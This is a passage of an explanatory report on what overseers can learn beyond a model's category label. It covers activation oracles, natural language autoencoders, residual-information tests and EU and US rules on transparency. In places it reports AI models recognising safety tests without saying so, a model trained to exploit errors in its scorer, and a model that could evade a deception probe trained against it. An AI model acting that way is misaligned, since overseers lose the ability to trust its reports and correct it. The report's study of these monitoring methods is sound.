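In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. In one method, the oracle wrote its answer freely and then rated its confidence from 0 to 100. In another, the researchers calculated the probability the oracle gave to each of the 20 possible words and took the most likely one. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), which is lower when confidence matches accuracy more closely.

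| Oracle | Free answer correct | Choice from 20 words correct | ECE of written confidence | ECE of word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 41% | 65% | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 23% | 53% | 0.75 | 0.08 |

Written confidence did not help identify correct answers. The Gemma 2 oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was right only 22% of the time. Word probabilities were much more useful. For every oracle, at least 90% of the answers in the top half by probability were correct. As with language-model judges, much of the useful information was in the output distribution but not in the written answer.

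Most wrong free answers named none of the 20 words, and were often generic replies such as "secret" or "password". When the oracle had to choose from the list, it found the correct word in a third to a half of these failures. But the list reintroduces human categories. If the true answer isn't on it, the method still has to pick a wrong one, and an auditor searching for an unknown hidden goal can't list the possibilities in advance.

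For such cases, Torrielli and colleagues suggest asking the same question 20 times with some randomness and using the share of responses that give the most common answer as the confidence score. With a standard level of randomness, this score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.89. An auditor could use it to decide which answers to check first, though an oracle can give the same wrong answer all 20 times.

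### Descriptions that must rebuild the activations

Oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two copies of a model together. One writes a description z of the activations h, and the other tries to rebuild h from the description alone. Training minimizes the average squared difference

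‖h − rebuilt h‖²

The researchers report that the rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the original activations for the models they evaluated. The remaining 20–40% could still contain something an overseer needs to know.

Before this training, the researchers taught the models with Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of a text. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions became garbled even as the rebuilt activations improved, so the training objective alone doesn't make descriptions readable. To check for a hidden code in the final descriptions, the researchers paraphrased them and translated them into French. This reduced the quality of the rebuilt activations only slightly, so the descriptions seem to convey most of their information through their ordinary meaning.

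A description can rebuild activations well and still contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. The rate of false claims about the input was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred across nearby tokens were more likely to be true. An overseer can check claims about the text against the text itself, but can't check a claim that the model suspects something in the same way.

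The descriptions have nevertheless led to useful discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. The training data confirmed the description, so the researchers did not have to rely on it.

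Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also searched for signs that Opus 4.6 recognized safety and ability tests without saying so. They read descriptions for 50 tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description indicated that the model thought it was being tested. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both conversations about designing tests. When the researchers made prompts more realistic, the rate of flagged transcripts stayed the same or fell.

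The rate is useful for comparisons, but it isn't the probability that the model believes it is being tested, because it depends on how many tokens the researchers read. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, researchers would wrongly flag 39% of transcripts by reading 50 descriptions in each, and 63% by reading 100.

Natural language autoencoders also helped AI auditors examine a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. With these tools, the auditors could find the root cause of its behavior without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help, because they revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the reason behind them.

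### Better reconstruction does not always mean better answers

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions of a model's activations could reveal things the model represents but can't report. They asked Qwen3 8B to identify the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 ways they asked, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the original text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger reader might not need the descriptions for these questions.

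Scores on all the tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though activations could be reconstructed from them more and more accurately. A developer who tracked only the reconstruction score would have missed this decline.

Rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones during a short final stage of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When Bazzani and Mossing did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. A vague claim is less likely to be false, so descriptions that tell the overseer very little can still score well on accuracy.

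### Do the descriptions explain behavior?

An overseer often wants to know why a model did something. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help with this in *Would this change your answer?* In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread code that defined the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, although the true range is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30 responses, so the original names had caused the mistake.

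The researchers collected many experiments like this and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change the model's behavior. Opus either saw only the transcript or could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or labeled sparse autoencoder features. None of the three tools improved its predictions, nor did they improve those of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

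The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but not the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6% of the cases where a change affected behavior. This may explain why the tools work better on models with secret words. A secret word stands out in the activations because it is absent from the text, whereas the names "max" and "min" were already in the prompt.

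Karvonen and colleagues note that they tested only behavior whose cause can be found by changing the prompt, but overseers need these tools most when no such experiment is possible. They also didn't let the predictors alter the activations, because that would come close to running the experiment.

Altering a model's activations can provide evidence about what causes its output. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit" before the model had written the word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description, then used the difference between the two versions to adjust the activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. If an overseer can edit the input, it is simpler to do that and rerun the model. For example, the hospital could lower the woman's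 lactate value in a copy of her record and see how much her score of 0.62 changes.

### Teaching a model a new word

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* proposed inventing words for machine concepts. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) developed a way to do this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They add a new word to a language model's vocabulary and train only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word as an input.

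The training examples define the word. For instance, the researchers ended each question with "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the blank, and paired it with a single-sentence answer. They then asked the model to describe the word or list synonyms. To test a description, they put it into a prompt in place of the word and measured

(result − normal behavior) / (training examples − normal behavior)

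A result of 100% means that the description changes the model's behavior as much as the training examples would suggest.

Across seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers, the new words averaged 92% in Gemma 3 4B and their longer descriptions averaged 83%. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the descriptions from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. The descriptions did not always work. A word that made Gemma use "like" more often scored 103%, but its description scored 32%.

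Hewitt and colleagues call words "machine-only synonyms" if they share a meaning for models but not for people. For example, when asked for synonyms of a new word for single-sentence answers, Gemma suggested "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the difference in length between its normal answers and the training examples. "Lack" had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to four.

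A description can therefore pass the prompt test and still mislead a person. An auditor who read that a model gives "lack answers" would probably expect answers with missing information rather than short ones. Checking whether people understand a description requires a separate test, such as having them read it and predict which of two answers the model would give.

The researchers also chose the concepts and supplied the examples, so the results mainly show that a model can describe something people have taught it. If an overseer wants a word for a concept that only the model has, someone must first find examples of that concept.

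### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and five colleagues compared AlphaZero's activations along the moves it preferred with those along alternatives it had considered and judged worse. They treated a pattern that separated the two as a candidate concept.

The researchers kept only candidate concepts that passed two filters, neither of which required the concept to have a human name. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that a weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves after training on positions that illustrated it. It also had to be new, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's own games represented it better than patterns from human games did.

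Four top grandmasters then solved chess puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to further examples, and tried new puzzles. All four improved. This is the best evidence here that people can learn a model's concepts without first translating them into familiar words. But with only four players, the study gives a poor estimate of how much others would gain, and practice may account for some of the improvement. The players could also have learned to choose the right moves using concepts that differ from AlphaZero's.

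Chess suits this approach because a player's moves can be compared with those of a program known to be stronger. Doctors, however, could learn to reproduce the model's scores, including the wrong ones, so the hospital would also have to compare the doctors' judgments with what happened to patients.

### A code that auditors can count

Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, proposes turning a model's activations into symbols before anyone tries to interpret them. The method learns a small set of reference patterns e₁, e₂, … and gives each list of activations z the number of the nearest one:

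symbol = the k that minimizes ‖z − eₖ‖

Liu applied this to V-JEPA 2, a video model that predicts hidden parts of a video without producing pictures or text. Liu left the model unchanged. The code used five of its eight possible symbols. This is a form of coarsening in which the groups come from the model's activations instead of a human scale.

An auditor can analyze the code's symbols with ordinary statistics. Liu compared videos of actions that differed in grasp angle, object shape or movement timing. In all three comparisons, the symbol frequencies differed by more than chance could plausibly explain.

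The differences were small, however. Each symbol provided 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the type of action, which Liu reports as 1.2–3.9% of the three bits that a symbol chosen from eight could carry. If each comparison involved two equally common types of action, identifying the type would take one bit, and a symbol would provide about 4–12% of that. An auditor could therefore detect a difference between large collections of videos, but could rarely identify the action in a single video from one symbol.

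Symbol 5 has no meaning until someone examines the cases that receive it and tests a proposed name on new ones. Liu suggests that a language model could eventually translate sequences of symbols into sentences, but overseers would have to check that translation too. Even without names, a hospital could record how often each symbol occurs. If symbol 5 rose from 10% of similar patients to 30% after a software update, the safety officer would know that the model now represents those patients differently and could look for the reason in their records and outcomes.

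## When should an overseer demand more than the category?

Exact scores, output distributions and readings of a model's activations take time to obtain and interpret. For a single decision, an overseer should ask for them if they could improve the decision enough to justify the effort. An auditor should ask for them if the category could hide errors. An institution can use its own past cases to help make both judgments.

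### What an exact score is worth

Suppose another hospital's "medium" category covers calibrated scores from 0.20 to 0.60. In this category, 80% of patients have a 25% risk of deteriorating and 20% have a 55% risk. Early treatment costs 40 units and prevents a loss of 100 units if the patient would have deteriorated.

With the label alone, staff know only the average risk, which is 0.80 × 25% + 0.20 × 55% = 31%. Treating everyone costs 40 units per patient, while treating no one costs an average of 31, so the best choice is not to treat.

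With exact scores, staff can treat only the patients whose risk exceeds 40%. The average cost is then

0.80 × 25 + 0.20 × 40 = 28

The score is therefore worth 3 units per "medium" patient. Its worth depends on the cost of treatment:

| Cost of treatment | Best choice with the label | Average cost with the label | Average cost with scores | Worth of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Treat everyone | 20 | 20 | 0 |
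| 30 | Treat everyone | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| 40 | Treat no one | 31 | 28 | 3 |
| 50 | Treat no one | 31 | 30 | 1 |
| 70 | Treat no one | 31 | 31 | 0 |

If treatment costs 70, it isn't worthwhile even for the patients at 55%, so the score can't change any decision. The score is most valuable when treatment costs 31, where it is worth 4.8 units. At that cost, someone with only the label has no reason to prefer treating or not treating.

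Even when the value is positive, staff may not need to see a number. If everyone faces the same costs, the hospital can gain the full 3 units by splitting "medium" into two categories at 0.40. In the stoplight experiment, fact-checkers did as well with well-placed categories as with exact probabilities.

Staff with private information, such as the ward doctor who learned why a patient's pulse was fast, may still need the score even where the table assigns it no value.

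### A test for residual information

A hospital that stores only labels won't know that its "medium" patients fall into two groups. If it also stores scores and outcomes, it can test for the residual information that a category leaves out. The score contains none if

P(outcome | category, score) = P(outcome | category)

An auditor can check this in four steps:

1. Collect past cases that received the same category, with the exact score and the outcome for each.
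2. Split them at random. Use one half to fit a formula that predicts the outcome from the score. On the other half, compare the formula's Brier score with that of a forecast that gives every case the category's average rate.
3. Add the output distribution to the formula, and then the activations. Check whether either one improves predictions on the second half.
4. Repeat the test for the other categories and for subgroups, such as patients over 70.

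In the example, giving every "medium" patient a 31% risk produces an expected Brier score of 0.214. Using the exact scores reduces it to 0.200, so the score contains residual information. The auditor's next step depends on what the test finds:

| Finding within a category | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Neither the score nor anything else improves the prediction | The category is enough for this outcome |
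| Risk varies with the score but stays on one side of the cut point for action | The category is enough, unless staff have private information |
| Risk varies across that cut point | A new cut point or the exact score |
| Patients with the same score face different events that need different responses | The output distribution |
| Activations predict outcomes that the score misses | Evidence from inside the model, and perhaps a better score |

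The test needs enough cases in each category. With 1,000 "medium" patients, the difference between event rates of 25% and 55% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. With 50 patients it is 17 points, so chance could explain the difference. Testing activations takes even more data, because a formula with hundreds of inputs can easily fit noise.

Subgroups matter because opposite patterns can cancel out. If risk rises with the score among surgical patients but falls among other patients, the score may appear useless across the whole category. In the knee-pain study, information missing from the grade accounted for much of the racial gap in pain. But if a subgroup contains only 100 of the 1,000 "medium" patients, the standard error rises to 12 points.

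The test can fail when outcomes are missing for some cases. A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose its officers approve low-scoring "medium" applicants only when an interview goes very well. The applicants they approve may repay as often as the high-scoring ones, which would make the score look useless. The bank could avoid this by approving a small random share of "medium" applicants and tracking their repayments.

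Treatment causes a similar problem. If doctors recognize the patients at 55% by eye and treat them successfully, these patients may deteriorate no more often than the rest, which would hide their risk. This probably happened with the pneumonia patients who had asthma. Hospitals can't ethically withhold treatment to find out, but they can record who received it and when. The data are easier to interpret if staff saw only the category, because then the exact score couldn't have influenced their choices.

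The test also fails when the recorded outcome is itself the human category. If an auditor uses the radiologist's grade as both, the grade predicts itself perfectly and the X-ray can't add anything, even if it contains a lot of information about pain. The auditor needs an independently recorded outcome, such as the patient's own report of pain. Content moderation often has no such outcome. A second review by people who haven't seen the original label would help, but it would still test the model against human categories.

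Even if activations improve the prediction, the model may not use that information, and tools for reading activations can mislabel it.

### Why should the prediction stay separate from the cut point?

A developer can train a model to estimate risk and weigh the harm from each kind of error afterwards, or build those weights into training. The economist Joshua Gans compares the two approaches in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). In the hospital example, the earlier rule for setting cut points gives 0.40, because unnecessary treatment wastes 40 units and failing to treat a patient who deteriorates loses 60 more units than treatment would have.

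To build these costs into training, the developer could give errors on patients who deteriorate a weight of 60 and errors on the others a weight of 40. For a patient with risk q, the model then does best by reporting

60q / [60q + 40(1 − q)]

A risk of 40% becomes a score of 0.50, so a standard cut point of 0.50 produces the same decisions. But a risk of 55% becomes 0.65, which would mislead a doctor who reads it as a probability. If the cost of treatment later rises to 70, the hospital must undo the old weights or retrain the model, whereas with a calibrated risk it only has to move the cut point.

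Building costs into training can also change what the model learns. Developers usually add limits on complexity that pull scores towards the middle, and Gans shows that cost weights can reduce the reward for telling patients apart. Suppose half the patients have a 20% risk and half have a 50% risk. A model that separates them lets the hospital treat only the higher-risk half, at an average cost of 30. If weighted training produces a model that sorts patients less well, into groups with true risks of 32% and 38%, neither group is worth treating. The average cost rises to 35, and no cut point can recover the lost distinction.

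Gans proves that separate training is at least as good for every decision if cost weights reduce this reward and the resulting models can be ranked by how informative they are. Some common weighting schemes don't reduce the reward, so developers would have to check theirs.

Gans also allows for an exception when people find exact probabilities hard to use, because a less informative output may then lead to better decisions. The loan specialists had a similar experience with exact scores. But a hospital can get the same benefit by training the model to estimate risk, storing the score and showing staff a category.

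Language models can confuse risk with cost even when a user states both. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on 200 cases from 20 datasets. They first asked for a probability, then started a new conversation, gave the same evidence along with the cost of each error, and asked for a decision. In one case, a student had passed none of nine courses. The cost was 100 for offering unnecessary support and 1,000 for failing to prevent a dropout, so support was worthwhile if the risk of dropout was above about 9%.

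When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, a quarter to a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Adding the costs also shifted their probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points, after allowing for random variation. The evidence had not changed, so the probabilities should have stayed the same.

In another test, the researchers removed one or both costs from half the cases and inserted an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Calculating a cut point requires both costs. The models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11–43% of cases, while always answering that nothing was missing would have been right in 50%.

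Training raised this to between 85% and 99.7%. For five of the six models, the best system used one trained version to check whether the costs were complete and another to make the decision. It handled 88–99% of cases correctly. These were small models, and larger ones may need less help. The researchers measured whether decisions fitted each model's own probabilities, not whether those probabilities were accurate.

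An overseer who receives a label such as "escalate" from a language model should ask for the probability the model gave before it received any costs, and for the costs used to set the cut point. Ordinary software can then compare the probability with the cut point.

### What does the law let overseers demand?

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to entitling overseers to more than the category. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that human overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly and override them. Neither article specifically requires an exact score. A hospital that wanted the score would have to argue that its staff can't interpret "medium" properly without it, and a residual-information test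 could support that argument.

Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. According to the National Law Review, the earlier date covers uses such as credit, employment and law enforcement, while the later one covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

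The same regulation gives some public bodies stronger powers, which have no equivalent for a nurse or loan officer. The EU's AI Office can order companies under its direct supervision to provide access to their systems, explain them and retain data. National bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation through the authorities that supervise the market.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which software to regulate partly by whether a doctor can check its recommendations. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, sets out four conditions that software must meet to avoid regulation as a medical device. The software must not analyze medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information, must support a health professional's decisions, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.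 Software that reads knee X-rays can't qualify because it analyzes images.

According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers meet the review condition by identifying the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and by describing in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA now considers time pressure under this condition, because it may prevent an independent review. An alert that calls for action within minutes may therefore remain a regulated device. The condition doesn't entitle doctors to the recommended information, but a developer who withholds it loses the exemption and must follow the rules for devices.

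The FDA has also become more open to risk scores. Its 2022 guidance stated that software did not qualify for the exemption if it gave a risk score or probability for a specific disease. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* reports that the 2026 version drops this statement. Software that gives a single recommendation still fails one of the exemption's conditions, but if only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA now chooses not to enforce the device rules. McDermott's *FDA loosens the reins* adds that the FDA's examples include a risk score, provided its inputs have established relevance to the recommendation. Developers therefore have less reason to hide a score from doctors.

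Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives applicants the right to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. These reasons, like risk categories, can be too coarse. Venable (2023) cites the regulation's example of a lender that considers only references from banks and similar institutions. That lender should give "insufficient bank references" as the reason, not the broader "insufficient credit references" on the sample form.

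The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that lenders using AI could not rely on the sample checklist if its reasons were inaccurate or not specific enough. The bureau withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with a 2022 circular on complex algorithms and dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said that it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and that the withdrawals were "not necessarily final". It also said that much of its guidance went beyond the law, but it didn't single out either circular.

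The withdrawal did not change Regulation B itself, so lenders must still give specific reasons. Bradley's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* reports that the bureau's April 2026 amendments mainly concern other matters, such as discrimination claims based on unequal effects. Liput's trade column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the bureau issued a new circular on AI and reasons for refusal. The column's description closely matches the withdrawn 2022 circular, so lenders should confirm that the new one exists before relying on it.

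Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons for refusing an applicant but does not require them to give exact scores. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to disclose any credit score from a credit report that they used in the refusal. An applicant may therefore receive both a score and reasons without learning how close they came to the lender's cutoff.

### Category first, score on request, records for auditors

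Institutions can give each overseer the amount of detail they need. On the invented ward, the nurse would first see "medium" and the action it requires. A tap would show the score of 0.62, the cut points on either side and the predicted events, such as a 41% chance of transfer to intensive care. Auditors could inspect the inputs, the output distribution, the activations and the category the nurse saw. The log would also record whether the nurse opened the score and what happened to the patient.

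*Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) provides some evidence about what the second layer should contain. In the study, nine doctors and five teachers looked at a mock AI screen and said how they would use it. They described 12 kinds of information and 60 types of action, and most often mentioned references to sources they already trusted, such as clinical guidelines. A teacher who saw an accuracy of 95% wanted to know what happened to the other 5%, and a doctor wanted answers to medical questions within 20 minutes. A score may therefore be more useful with a link to the relevant guideline and someone to call. The study was small, though, and participants only described what they would do.

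Showing the score only on request takes less of the nurse's attention, but the nurse may not know when to ask. In the other hospital, patients at 25% and 55% both appear as "medium". If checking a score takes 4 units of staff time, checking every patient isn't worthwhile, because the average gain is only 3 units per patient. But treating a patient at 55% saves 15 units, so it's still worth checking the 20% of patients with that score. The software could identify these patients and show their scores without waiting for a request.

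Stored activations can reveal what was in a patient's record, because activation oracles can sometimes reconstruct nearby text from them. Hospitals should therefore protect activations as carefully as the record itself. The volume of data can also be large. A model like FlatASCEND, with 384 numbers at ten points for each token, would produce 3.84 million numbers for a record of 1,000 tokens, or about 369 million per patient per day if it updated every 15 minutes.

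A hospital could instead keep the inputs and the exact version of the model, then recompute activations when an auditor needs them. If the model simulates random futures, the hospital must also keep the random seed. It should still store the score and category that staff saw, because Allegheny County could not recreate its faulty scores later.

More detail can also make a system easier to game. A fraudster who sees a score move from 0.48 to 0.49 learns that a small change to an application helped. If the system showed only "refused", the fraudster would learn nothing until the application crossed the cut point. Staff can game the system too. A nurse who sees 0.69 and wants the critical care team to come might keep measuring the patient's pulse until the score reaches 0.70. Auditors can look for an unusual number of scores just above the cut point, although honest repeat measurements could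 produce the same pattern.

Developers may also weaken an internal check by training against it. If they reward a model for a low score on a probe for deception, the model might become more honest, or it might represent deception in a way that the probe misses. Auditors should therefore keep some probes and test cases that the developers never use in training.
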